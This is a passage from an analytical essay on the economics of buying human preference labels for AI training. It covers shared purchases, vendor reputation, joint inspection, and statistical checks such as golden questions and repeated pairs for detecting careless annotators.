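"Too much" here means too much for the labs and the sources. The 2017 and 2019 papers count only the gains and losses of those two groups, not those of the people who use the resulting AI. When two labs improve equally and neither wins customers from the other, the labs may gain little, but all their users get a better model. Suppose ζ is 0.75 and users value better data at another $1 per unit of variance. The efficient sum is then $3, so the labs' $2.67 is too low.

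### Models in which buyers pay for too little

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies a more general version of this problem. Several parties, the principals, each offer payments to one agent whose action they can't see. They all observe the same outcome, and the agent cares only about the total payment it will receive.

Bernheim and Whinston first show that, whatever action the agent takes, the principals together pay as little as possible for it. Each principal can cancel out the others' offers and replace them with any total contract it likes, so if a cheaper contract would produce the same action, some principal would switch to it.

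The principals may still choose the wrong action. If the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average pay, separate principals can reach the same outcome as if they had cooperated. This agrees with Westenbroek and colleagues' result for uncoupled payments, since a single agent has no other agents whose pay it could affect. As in the data model, how the principals divide the cost is almost entirely undetermined.

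If the agent dislikes risk, effort is usually too low. Stronger incentives make the agent's pay less predictable, and somebody has to compensate it for the risk. A principal who strengthens the incentives weighs the full extra cost against only a share of the benefit, which is one-fifth if there are five principals. The proof assumes, roughly, that getting more effort requires a steeper reward scheme.

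For annotators, risk aversion reduces effort and coupling increases it, but neither line of research works out which effect is larger when both are present. Liu and colleagues model preference annotators directly but consider only one company, so the question doesn't arise in their model.

In the standard economic model of voluntary contributions, buyers pay for too little of a public good even when there is no risk. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods*, each household divides its income between its own consumption and a public good, such as street lighting, which it buys at a constant price. A chapter of course notes also called *Public goods* explains that everyone would be better off if they all bought more together, but nobody wants to buy more alone. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) proves under weak assumptions that such a model has exactly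 one equilibrium.

This applies to the two labs that aren't rivals if, instead of offering contracts, each pays for extra care at a constant price of one dollar per unit of effort. A lab stops paying when another dollar would bring it less than a dollar's worth of accuracy, which happens once total spending reaches $2.77. If one lab has already spent that much, the other adds nothing. Total spending is therefore $2.77 however many labs there are, while the efficient amount is $3.47 for two labs and $4.38 for five.

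*Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that in a model of this type, the fraction of people who contribute falls to zero as the population grows. Andreoni concluded that the model explains charity badly because it doesn't match even basic facts about real giving. This objection may matter less for AI labs, because companies have less reason than charitable donors to give out of kindness.

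The two models give different results because the other labs' payments respond differently. In Westenbroek and colleagues' model, every lab promises beforehand to pay more for more accurate data. When one lab gets the annotators to work harder, the others' payments rise automatically, and the first lab can reduce its own fee. In the contributions model, the other labs have already decided how much to pay, so a lab that pays for more careful work bears the whole cost.

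Most shared sales of data seem closer to the contributions model. According to *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (2023), sellers on most real data marketplaces, including those of Snowflake and Amazon Web Services, set a price for each dataset and let buyers choose. A buyer pays that price whether or not the seller was careful. These marketplaces sell many kinds of data, and contracts for preference labels may differ.

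A mixed case is also plausible, in which one lab commissions the labels and pays for accuracy, and the vendor later sells a copy to a second lab at a list price. If the first lab ignores the resale, it sets *a* at $4 and the annotators spend $2.77, as in an exclusive sale. The two labs together then lose 31 cents per estimate compared with the efficient outcome, about eight times what they lose when both offer contracts and effort is too high. If the first lab expects the copy to go to a rival, its γ falls and it will pay for even less accuracy.

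These models leave out the risk of losing future business over bad labels and the possibility that labs inspect the data before they pay. Either can give a vendor a reason to take care even when the price doesn't depend on quality.

### Buying together

The two labs could avoid these problems by forming a consortium and offering a single contract. The consortium values accuracy at $8, so it sets a at $8 and gets the efficient $3.47 of effort. It has no reason to raise a above $8, because there is no other lab to shift costs onto. The members still have to divide the bill, but they can negotiate this before they buy.

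*Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena, 2026) notes that buyers who depend on the same action and want to maximise their total gain can be treated as one buyer with a combined goal. The paper's model is about an agent who does separate work for each buyer, as when several hospitals hire one ambulance company. The buyers pool what they observe and pay according to all of it. Even two identical buyers can then gain up to about n times as much as they would separately, where n is the number of actions the agent can choose from.

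Cooperation between buyers works because together they have more evidence of how the agent behaves, which is especially useful when they can't impose fines. Labs that receive copies of one dataset wouldn't gain in this way, since every copy contains the same evidence. They might gain if they commissioned separate batches from one vendor and compared the results. In an earlier model that Bhaskar and colleagues cite, however, buyers who cooperate only partially end up worse off than if they had acted alone.

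A consortium of labs has to stop its members from making side deals with the vendor. Bernheim and Whinston propose a risk-neutral intermediary that collects payments from all the principals and contracts with the agent. This would get as much effort as full cooperation among the principals, even from an agent who dislikes risk, but only if the principals can't also deal with the agent directly. If they can, each will try to adjust the agent's total incentive to suit itself.

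A vendor could be such an intermediary, since a company can bear more risk than its annotators. However, the proposal requires every lab to pay the vendor according to the outcome. A vendor that charges each lab a fixed price has no more reason to encourage effort than it had before.

Westenbroek and colleagues (2017) suggest another kind of intermediary, a trusted market-maker, but don't work out the details. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) shows how one could work. A broker sells data to several buyers who want to estimate the same average, and passes all the revenue to the data collectors. It gives nearly all the work to the cheapest collector and asks the second cheapest for a single data point as a check. Buyers' prices and collectors' earnings depend on the gap between the two collectors' reports.

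Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy let collectors invent data, which Westenbroek and colleagues rule out. They prove that no useful scheme can then make honest work the best choice regardless of what others do, because a collector can make up numbers without risk if nobody else collects anything. Under their scheme, honest work is the best choice if the other collector is honest too. They assume that the broker knows how much each buyer values accuracy. A real consortium would have to ask its members, and a lab that expects to pay in proportion to its answer has a reason to understate how much it values accuracy.

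Labs can cooperate even when they are rivals. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) considers companies that compete on the quality of their models and can exchange data they already own. There is always an agreement, possibly to share only part of the data, that leaves every company better off than not sharing. The gains are largest when the learning task is hard or when the companies already hold similar data. But these companies don't have to pay anyone to produce the data carefully, so the result doesn't show that they could also agree on how much care to pay for.

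Joint buying also carries a risk for customers. In *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion* (1985), Bernheim and Whinston describe rival companies that hire the same marketing agent. Each company chooses its own price and commission scheme, but they can still end up charging the prices they would have fixed together. Their 1986 paper mentions that the law forbids companies in one industry from explicitly cooperating when they delegate decisions to a common agent. AI labs that wanted to buy labels together would therefore need legal advice first.

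The labs would also need to agree on which answers are better. In Westenbroek and colleagues' model, all the labs want to estimate the same thing, but in practice one lab may want short, blunt answers and another long, friendly ones. A consortium would probably find it easier to write joint instructions for judging factual accuracy than for judging tone.

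## Theory: how reputation, inspection and exclusivity change the vendor's choice

A vendor that sells a finished dataset at a fixed price is paid the same for careless labels as for careful ones. It may still take care, because a lab that finds bad labels can buy its next dataset elsewhere. Selling to several labs gives the vendor more customers to lose, but each may bring in less profit and be less likely to notice poor work. Whether resale leads to more or less care depends on the size of these effects.

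### What a good reputation has to earn

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing customers is enough to make a seller keep its promises about quality. In their model, no court enforces those promises, and buyers learn a product's quality only after paying for it. If a seller cheats one buyer, all the others hear about it and stop trusting the seller.

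Even this punishment fails if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of careful work. The seller then makes no profit by staying honest, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and it always cheats. Buyers expect this and pay only for the lowest quality. To get careful work, buyers have to pay enough above its cost that the seller's future profits are worth more than what it could save by cheating once.

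Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, an early version of an article from 1983, worked out the lowest price that keeps a seller honest:

p = c + r(c − c₀)

Here c is the cost of a careful product, c₀ is the cost of the worst product the seller could pass off as careful, and r is the interest rate over the time between sales. A seller that cheats once and leaves the market saves c − c₀. The premium equals the interest on that saving, which makes honesty just as profitable as cheating.

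Suppose a careful dataset costs $1 million to make, a careless one costs $600,000, and r is 10%. The vendor then needs a premium of $40,000. If buyers have only a 30% chance of noticing poor quality after each sale, Shapiro's model replaces r with r/0.3, and the premium rises to about $133,000. If buyers always notice, but only after three sales instead of one, the premium is about $132,000. Preference labels are likely to need a high premium for both reasons, since a lab may learn little about their quality until it has trained a model.

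### One customer to lose, or four

Both papers are about products such as household appliances, where each buyer gets a separate item. But buyers of a dataset all get copies of the same data, so the vendor has taken care for all of them or for none. A simple model, invented here for illustration, extends the papers' reasoning to datasets.

Care costs the vendor k, however many copies it sells. Each of n labs has a probability q of catching careless work. A lab that catches it withdraws future business that would have earned the vendor a profit of R. If the labs keep their findings to themselves, the vendor takes care when

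nqR ≥ k

The left side is the profit that the vendor expects to lose by being careless. If one lab's discovery reaches all the others, the vendor loses every customer as soon as any lab catches it. When the labs' checks are independent, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, and the condition becomes

[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]nR ≥ k

The table shows how much profit a vendor expects to lose by being careless. If care costs $100,000, it is worthwhile wherever that loss is at least $100,000.

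| | Labs keep findings to themselves | Findings reach every lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 lab, R = $200,000, q = 30% | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 4 labs, R = $200,000, q = 30% | $240,000 | $608,000 |
| 4 labs, R = $50,000, q = 30% | $60,000 | $152,000 |
| 4 labs, R = $50,000, q = 10% | $20,000 | $69,000 |

With a single lab, the vendor does better by being careless. With four labs that are each as profitable as the first, it takes care even if the labs never talk to each other. But if sharing the data cuts the profit from each lab to a quarter, the vendor has no more to lose than it had with one lab, so it is careless again. If each lab also checks less because it hopes the others will check, the vendor risks only $20,000.

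When labs don't tell each other about bad work, resale therefore encourages care only if it raises the vendor's total future profit proportionally more than it lowers each lab's chance of catching bad work. Resale encourages care much more easily when labs share what they find. With four labs and a q of 30%, the chance that at least one catches the vendor is 76%. Care then remains profitable until the profit from each lab falls below about $33,000, compared with about $83,000 if the labs don't communicate.

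The 76% figure depends on the labs using different checks. Their copies of the data are identical, so labs that all run the same test will either all catch the problem or all miss it. The chance of discovery is then still 30%, and if they do find the problem, spreading the news adds nothing because every lab already knows.

Labs can also blame a careful vendor by mistake. Suppose each lab wrongly complains about careful labels 5% of the time, and all four labs leave after a single complaint. The vendor's gain from taking care then falls from $152,000 to $115,000 in the third row and from $69,000 to $32,000 in the fourth. In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) studied buyers who can't judge quality perfectly even after using a product, and found that the form of word of mouth can greatly affect the outcome.

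In the model, each departure is a separate loss, but one departure could end a line of business. Suppose each new dataset costs $1 million to make and four labs pay $300,000 each, leaving a profit of $200,000. If one lab leaves and the vendor can't replace it, the other three labs' payments don't cover the cost, and the vendor loses the entire profit. The vendor then has as much reason to take care when the labs never talk to each other as when they do. Rogerson also found that higher fixed costs can lead to higher quality.

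R includes only business that the vendor expects to get. A vendor that is clearing out old datasets, or selling to labs it doesn't expect to deal with again, has little future business to lose, however many copies it sells.

### Why labs may check too little and tell nobody

Each lab decides how thoroughly to inspect the data. In the last row of the table, each of the four labs has a 10% chance of catching careless work, which gives them a combined chance of 34%. They need a combined chance of 50% to make the vendor take care. They can reach it if each lab raises its own chance to 16%, but if three stay at 10%, the fourth has to reach 31%. All four get the better labels whichever labs do the extra checking, so inspection is a public good and each lab has an incentive to free-ride.

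Once inspection has made the vendor careful, the labs find nothing wrong and can save money by checking less. If the vendor notices, being careless becomes profitable again.

Some checking will continue anyway, because it helps the lab that does it. *Selling Training Data* (2026) models a buyer that can choose how to combine purchased data with its own. A lab that knows which labels are bad can leave them out, and it benefits even if no other lab checks. This keeps q above a minimum that depends on how well labs can recognise careless labels.

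A lab that finds bad labels may also keep quiet, since it gains an advantage over rivals that train on them. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) considers companies that could pool their data and whose market shares depend on how their models compare. It argues that companies in different markets are more likely to cooperate than close rivals are. But companies usually need overlapping customers to find each other's data useful, as *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* notes. Both papers are about exchanging data, but a warning about bad labels also improves a rival's model. The labs that would benefit most from a warning are therefore often the ones that the lab that found the bad labels least wants to help.

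The vendor can also pay a lab that discovers bad labels not to warn the others. Suppose R is $50,000 and one of four labs discovers them. The vendor loses $50,000 if that lab leaves quietly and $200,000 if it warns the others, so it would pay up to $150,000 to prevent the warning, perhaps as a refund or a discount. The lab that complained would be better off, but the other three would keep training on bad labels.

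*Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), which draws on field research into data trading, describes reputation as a central way for buyers to infer quality. This suggests that some information about sellers circulates, although the finding isn't specific to preference labels or to buyers as competitive as AI labs.

### Why a copy is worth less when a rival has one

Although data is a non-rival good, a competitor's copy can still cost a lab customers. Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues (2022), in *Selling Information in Competitive Environments*, model this with companies that each choose between two actions, such as which of two products to offer a customer. Only the seller of the information knows which action is right. With two companies, each one's payoff is

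v × (1 if it chooses correctly − α if its rival chooses correctly)

The number v is how much success is worth to the company, and α measures how much it suffers from its rival's success.

Suppose there are two labs, v is $1 million for each, and α is 0.6. A lab without the information guesses, and is right half the time. The average payoffs are:

| | Payoff to a lab that has the information | Payoff to a lab that doesn't |
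|---|---|---|
| Both labs have it | $0.4 million | – |
| Only one lab has it | $0.7 million | −$0.1 million |

In a shared sale, each lab will pay up to $0.5 million, the difference in value between having the information and being the only lab without it. For exclusive use, a lab will pay up to $0.8 million if it believes the vendor would otherwise sell to its rival. The vendor earns more from two shared sales, which bring in $1 million, than from one exclusive sale.

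If v is instead $2 million for one of the labs, two shared sales bring in $1.5 million, but that lab would pay $1.6 million for exclusive use, so the vendor prefers to sell only to it. Bonatti and colleagues solve a harder version, in which the seller doesn't know how much each buyer values success. They also find that competition between buyers makes exclusive sales more profitable. Their seller can give the excluded buyer wrong advice, but if it does so too often, the buyer will ignore the advice.

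In this model, rivalry raises the exclusive price and leaves the shared price unchanged. The rival's copy hurts a lab whether or not the lab buys one too, so the lab will pay $0.5 million for a shared copy at any value of α. When the labs are equally large and α is below 1, each customer pays less under a shared sale than under an exclusive one, but the vendor has more total revenue to lose and so more reason to take care. If α is above 1, the labs would be better off if neither had the information, yet each would still buy it to avoid falling behind.

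The model treats the value of success as fixed, but selling the same data to several labs could lower it. If labs that train on the same labels end up with similar models, customers will have less reason to prefer one over another, and the labs may have to cut their prices. The data would then be worth less to all of them, and R could fall as sharply as it does in the table of four labs.

### When a seller gains by adding noise

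Research on selling information to competitors began with financial markets. A tip that a share is cheap is worth less when more traders have it, because their buying pushes up the price until no profit is left. *A monopolistic market for information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1986) showed that a seller of such tips may earn more by making them less accurate. The seller does best by adding different random errors to each trader's tip, so that the errors don't affect the market price.

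García and Sangiorgi (2011), in *Information Sales and Strategic Trading*, found that a seller of information does best by either offering very imprecise information to as many traders as possible or offering the most precise information it can to a small number.

Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi (2019), in *Information Sale and Competition*, studied companies that buy a forecast of demand for their products. If the companies compete by setting prices, each wants its price to move with the others', so the forecast is worth more when rivals have it too. The seller then offers its best forecast to everyone. If they compete by choosing how much to produce, a company that expects high demand wants to produce more, but this is less profitable if rivals have the same forecast and do the same. When this effect is strong enough, the seller earns more by excluding some companies or by adding noise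 to the forecast.

Bimpikis and colleagues measure rivalry between companies on a scale where 0 means that their decisions don't affect each other and more negative numbers mean stronger rivalry. In their example, the seller's forecast is twice as precise as what each company already knows, where precision is one divided by the variance. Once rivalry passes −3, the seller should either sell to fewer companies or sell a less precise forecast. At −5, their formula gives the same profit for selling the full forecast to 60% of the companies as for selling all of them a version with a third of the precision. Either strategy earns 6.67% more than selling the full forecast to everyone. The gain rises to 40.83% at −10 and 120.42% at −20.

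The noise in these models keeps competing buyers from all acting alike because it differs from buyer to buyer. Careless annotation doesn't have this effect, because it puts the same errors in every copy. Under strong rivalry, the seller's profit in Bimpikis and colleagues' model is proportional to the precision of its own information, so a vendor whose annotators are careless would earn less.

However, rivalry reduces the reward for accuracy. Suppose a seller starts with the same precision as the companies and could double it. According to the paper's formulas, doubling it would be worth 70% less to the seller when rivalry is at −5 than when there is none. A vendor facing that rivalry would still gain from better labels, but it would be willing to spend less on them.

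These results apply only loosely to preference labels. Labels help a lab improve a model over many months, whereas a forecast helps a company make one decision. Nobody has measured whether labs would be on the positive or the negative side of this scale. A vendor could imitate the added noise by selling each lab a different random part of a dataset. One lab's inspection would then reveal less about what the others had bought.

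The paper also considers leakage, where companies can partly work out what their rivals bought by watching how those rivals act. Leakage gives the seller more reason to restrict or degrade the information. An AI lab might similarly learn from a rival's released model without buying the labels used to train it.

### Inspecting together

Labs could respond to free-riding by jointly paying for one inspection. In the example with four labs and an R of $50,000, the vendor takes care if it expects careless work to lose it at least $100,000. If each lab acts only on its own findings, every lab needs a check that catches careless work half the time. If all four receive the same report, one such check is enough, and each lab pays a quarter of the cost.

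A neutral inspector could also examine the full dataset before any lab buys it. This would avoid the verification paradox, because the vendor would have to show the data only to the inspector.

A lab would still prefer to read the report without paying for it. The members could keep the report to themselves, but then the vendor would lose fewer customers if they caught bad work. If one of the four labs stays out and never notices bad work, the vendor risks only $150,000 of future profit, and the joint check has to succeed 67% of the time instead of 50%.

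A single inspector may also rely on a single test. A vendor that learns how the test works can concentrate its effort on what the test measures. If the labs already run different checks, sharing the results may work better than replacing those checks with a single inspector. Four independent checks that each catch 30% of careless work will together catch 76% of it. But the labs would have to agree to report what they find, and it would be hard to prove that one of them had withheld a result.

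Even a crude joint inspection can help by setting a minimum standard. Shapiro shows that a higher minimum reduces the premium sellers need, because they have less to gain by cheating. Suppose a basic test forces the vendor to do $40,000 of the $100,000 of careful work. The vendor can then save only $60,000 by neglecting the rest, so a possible loss of $60,000 is just enough to deter it. The vendor faces that loss with the single lab in the first row of the table and with the four quiet labs in the third.

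### Exclusive use for a limited time

A vendor could sell a dataset to one lab first and to others six months later. The first lab would pay extra for its head start, and the vendor would still earn money from the later sales.

Suppose the first lab's future business is worth $150,000 to the vendor and the lab has a 30% chance of catching careless work. Three later labs are worth $30,000 each, and each has a 10% chance of catching it. If the labs don't share their findings, a careless vendor expects to lose $54,000, slightly less than the $60,000 it would expect to lose with one permanently exclusive buyer. If findings reach every lab, the expected loss is about $118,000 and careful work is more profitable. In this example, a head start encourages care only when the later labs learn what the first one found.

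The first lab to buy has little reason to tell other labs whether the labels are good, because it would rather see its rivals buy bad ones. The vendor could pay the first lab a share of later sales, but this would reward it for praising the labels even if they were bad. A repeat order from the first lab might be a more reliable signal, since a lab is unlikely to spend its own money on bad labels just to mislead competitors.

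The delay also has drawbacks. The later labs can't discover a problem until they have the data, and the vendor cares less about losses that are further in the future. Preference labels may also lose value quickly as the labs' models change. If the labels are nearly worthless after six months, the arrangement is effectively an exclusive sale.

The first lab must also trust the vendor not to sell early, and an early sale could be hard to detect. *Neither Consent nor Property* identifies copying and other leakage as the main threat to dataset markets, because they make it impossible to keep prices up. As a remedy, *Non-Rival Data as Rival Products* (2025) proposes processing data so that the seller can control who uses it and for what.

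Permanent exclusivity would avoid some of these problems, but a sole buyer can push the price down. *Market Design for AI* (2026) analyses a market in which many creators license their work to one AI company. The company has so much bargaining power that creators put too little effort into quality, and the most original creators cut back the most. A vendor that depends on one large lab could be in a similar position. Even though no rival has a copy, the lab would leave the vendor little profit, so its R would be low.

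A licence can also limit how long the buyer may use the data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that in large licensing deals, buyers typically pay a fixed fee to use data for a set period, and that exclusive access costs more. When a licence expires, the vendor risks losing the renewal if the data is poor. But a lab that has already trained on the labels keeps most of the benefit, so it has little reason to renew unless the vendor keeps adding new ones. A subscription to fresh labels would therefore give the vendor more reason to take care than a single sale of a finished file, whether the vendor had one subscriber or several.

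## Measurement: whether a lab can tell careful labels from careless ones

The examples above assume that a lab has a 10% or 30% chance of catching careless work. The real chance depends on which test the lab runs, how many labels it covers and how much the vendor knows about the test. Labs can often measure a vendor's average quality at a reasonable cost, but they can rarely tell whether one annotator has become slightly careless.

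### How many labels a lab has to check

Telling careful labels from careless ones is easiest when the lab knows the right answer to every pair it checks. Suppose a careful annotator is right 80% of the time, and a careless one, who flips a coin on every sixth pair, is right 75% of the time. The lab wants to accuse a careful annotator at most 5% of the time and catch the careless one at least 80% of the time (80% power).

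If the lab checks n labels from someone whose true accuracy is p, the share of right answers varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The lab needs a pass mark that is 1.645 standard deviations below 80%, so that only 5% of careful annotators fail, and 0.842 standard deviations above 75%, so that 80% of careless ones do:

0.80 − 1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20/n) = 0.75 + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25/n)

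This gives an n of roughly 420 and a pass mark of 76.8%. Larger drops in accuracy are much easier to detect:

| Accuracy of the careless work | Labels to check |
|---|---|
| 78% | 2,530 |
| 75% | 420 |
| 70% | 110 |
| 60% | 30 |

Few annotators on a typical project label 420 pairs. In NVIDIA's project, annotators averaged roughly 20 to 30 judgements each. With so few, NVIDIA couldn't have told an annotator who was right 80% of the time from one who was right 75% of the time, even if it had known every right answer.

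It could have judged the vendors, though. Rechecking 420 random labels from an order is enough to tell whether its average accuracy is closer to 80% or 75%, and in an order of 40,000 pairs that is only about 1% of the labels. Smaller orders require rechecking a larger share. For 1,000 pairs, the lab needs about 300 checks, almost a third of the order.

Labs that buy copies of the same dataset can split the checking. If five labs each check 84 different labels and add up their counts, they have an 80% chance of catching the drop to 75%, compared with 32% for each lab alone. They should share the counts and not just their verdicts, because if all five act whenever any one of them complains, they catch careless work 86% of the time but also wrongly accuse a careful vendor 23% of the time.

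### When people honestly disagree

Most preference pairs have no known right answer, so a lab has to compare the label with someone else's opinion. It can ask an expert to label some pairs again, or compare annotators with each other. Liu and colleagues worked out how much an expert's opinion reveals. If a fraction p of people prefer the first answer, the expert picks it with probability q, and the annotator takes care with probability η, the two agree with probability

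½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

The table assumes the expert has typical tastes, so q equals p. It compares a careful annotator with one who flips a coin on every fifth pair, using the same 5% and 80% targets as before.

| People who prefer the more popular answer | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careless on one pair in five | Labels to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 16 |
| 90% | 82% | 75.6% | 240 |
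| 80% | 68% | 64.4% | 1,060 |
| 70% | 58% | 56.4% | 5,900 |

Honest disagreement limits the agreement rate. On pairs where people split 70 to 30, a perfectly careful annotator agrees with the expert only 58% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also calculated the fewest checks that any test could need on four preference datasets, even if the tester knew exactly how people were divided over each pair. For three of them, a test would need at least 100 to 500 checks per annotator to keep its errors to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. The calculation is rough, since they estimated how divided people were partly from reward models and GPT-4's scores. But if an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them. With that much expert work, the lab might do just as well to have experts label all the pairs,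 though it would still need a way to check their work.

Recent datasets report very different levels of agreement. In *TaP* (2025), which compared human and AI annotators, people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, above the 60–75% that the paper gives for comparison. Other projects report kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

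*Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.41 to 0.45 for people choosing between descriptions of sounds. If there were two options and people chose each equally often, that would be about 70–72% agreement.

Kappa corrects for agreement that would be expected by chance. When two people checked test materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems use stored preferences, they agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgements. But both gave almost every item the same verdict, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, and kappa was −0.01. Their high agreement therefore didn't show that they could recognise items that deserved a different verdict.

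Wang and colleagues report a much higher kappa for NVIDIA's labels, 0.89 overall and 0.857 for the multilingual part. Their version of kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and they calculated it after filtering out the labels that disagreed most. They give this filtering as one reason for the high figure.

Filtering alone can produce a high kappa. Suppose three annotators choose at random among NVIDIA's six grades, which run from −3 to 3 without a zero, and the lab discards every pair on which their grades are more than two points apart. The remaining labels have a weighted kappa of 0.83. The lab would also have discarded 72% of the pairs, and that share is a better warning sign than the kappa. NVIDIA's labels were clearly not random, because they trained good reward models, but a buyer who sees only a filtered dataset can't rely on its kappa.

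A lab can compare annotators with each other to identify one who differs from the rest of the team. But the vendor can fake agreement, so to judge the vendor, the lab needs outsiders to relabel a random sample.

### Asking the same person twice

A lab can get around differences in taste by comparing annotators with themselves. Liu and colleagues propose giving each annotator some of the pairs twice. Coin flips match half the time, while careful choices match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ is the chance that a careful annotator is in effect guessing the second time. The overall chance of a match is

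½ + η(1 − δ)/2

This doesn't depend on how divided other people are. If δ is small, the test needs far fewer checks than an expert does. Liu and colleagues set δ to 0.02 in their main simulation of payment schemes.

People may be much less consistent than that. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Taken at face value, 68% implies a δ of 0.64, and a lab would then need about 1,060 repeated pairs to spot someone who is careless on one pair in five. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the ten may have been careless, and others may have changed their answer to "about the same". A shorter gap would make people more consistent, but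 they might also remember and repeat a careless answer.

The test catches annotators who answer at random, but it misses those who follow a careless rule, such as always picking the longer answer, because their labels are perfectly consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that it also misses annotators who misunderstand the task. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent while rating different things.

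Checking annotators for consistency can also penalise careful people who have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave nearly random answers on some issues. When Ghafouri's team removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A lab that drops inconsistent annotators may therefore change what its model learns without knowing whether those annotators were careless or undecided.

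Repeated pairs test only the individual annotator, and the lab has to include them while labeling is under way. A lab that buys a finished dataset can use only the repeats already in it, and a vendor that knows which pairs are repeats can copy the earlier answers.

### Golden questions

A golden question is a task whose right answer the buyer already knows, mixed in with ordinary tasks. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions should have nearly certain answers, since otherwise a different answer could reflect taste rather than carelessness. They should also look like ordinary tasks, so that annotators don't save their effort for them.

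They find such questions with a reward model. The lab takes the pairs whose preferred response the model predicts with the most certainty, and can ask experts to review them. On most of the six datasets they tried, the predictions for the most certain tenth of pairs matched the recorded preferences more than 90% of the time. They recommend using between a few tens and about a hundred golden questions, because annotators can game a very small set.

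They also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each person chose the safer of two answers in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions, and earned a bonus worth half the base payment for getting both right. Half of the participants got real golden questions. The others got the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. The table shows how accurate people were on the seven ordinary pairs:

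| | Passed both checks | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Questions with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Real golden questions separated good annotators from poor ones somewhat better, but the four-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance with so few people and questions. The experiment shows that golden questions help to sort annotators, but it had no group without them, so it can't show whether they make annotators work harder.

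Golden questions have obvious answers, so they test care only on easy pairs. An annotator who skims each pair, answers the obvious ones and guesses the rest will pass. A vendor could also run the same reward model as the lab to work out which pairs are likely to be golden. Choosing the golden questions at random from a large pool of clear pairs would make this harder.

Leaks are a more serious problem when several labs use one vendor. The vendor handles all their orders, and a pair that appears in two of them, or that unusually many annotators receive, is probably a golden question. Suppose annotators are right on 75% of ordinary pairs but already know the answers to a fifth of the golden questions. Their score on the golden questions is then

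0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%

Careless annotators who have seen leaked golden questions can score the same on them as careful annotators, so checking more questions from the same set doesn't help. Each lab needs its own questions and has to replace them regularly, which is expensive for a lab that places only small orders.

A lab can use golden questions to judge the vendor as well as individual annotators if it averages the results over many annotators and the vendor can't recognise the questions. A lab that buys a copy of a finished dataset can't add its own golden questions. It can ask how annotators did on the first buyer's, but it has to trust whoever reports the result.

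### Paying according to the checks

Both papers on preference annotators also compare how well a lab can do by tying pay to the checks with the full-information outcome, which is what the lab would achieve if it could see effort and pay for it directly. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, the test statistic is the share of n checked labels that match either an expert's label or the annotator's own earlier answer. Each label matches with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how much the check reveals. For repeated pairs, c is 1 − δ. For an expert with typical tastes, c is 0.64 if 90% of people prefer the same answer and 0.16 if 70% do.

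The lab can pay a fixed bonus to everyone who reaches a pass mark, or it can pay in proportion to the share that passes. As the number of checks grows, the lab's shortfall from the full-information outcome shrinks in proportion to

1/√(n log n) for the bonus, and 1/n for proportional pay

Going from 100 to 400 checks cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its original size under a bonus contract, and to 25% under proportional pay. No contract shrinks the shortfall faster than 1/n, where n is the number of checks.

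The shortfall is what the lab pays risk-averse annotators for the chance that careful work fails the test through bad luck. A bonus reduces this risk slowly because, when the lab checks more labels, careful annotators become almost certain to pass and can then save effort by working only slightly above the pass mark. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove the same rate for a broader class of bonus schemes, in which the lab estimates the annotator's effort from golden questions by maximum likelihood, picking the level of effort that best explains the answers. In their view, the one advantage of a bonus is that the pass mark gives the lab clearer control over annotators' effort.

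A lab needs more checks when each check reveals less about whether annotators took care. According to the formulas in *How Humans Help LLMs*, a lab that uses proportional pay and wants annotators to take care on 90% of pairs needs about 23 times as many checks when people split 70 to 30 on the pairs as when they split 90 to 10.

The same paper shows that if an annotator doesn't mind risk, proportional pay reaches the full-information outcome however few labels the lab checks. A large vendor may fit that assumption better than a single annotator does. But the less informative a check is, the more pay has to depend on its result. Pay must vary four times as steeply with the pass rate for the 70–30 pairs as for the 90–10 pairs, and few vendors would accept a contract that could cost them several times the price of the order.

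### Labels that come from a chatbot

Annotators can also save effort by copying from a chatbot, which NVIDIA's guidelines banned. Software that detects AI-written text is little help because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a choice between two answers contains no writing style to analyse. Labs can ask annotators to explain their choices in writing, as NVIDIA did, but a chatbot can write those explanations too.

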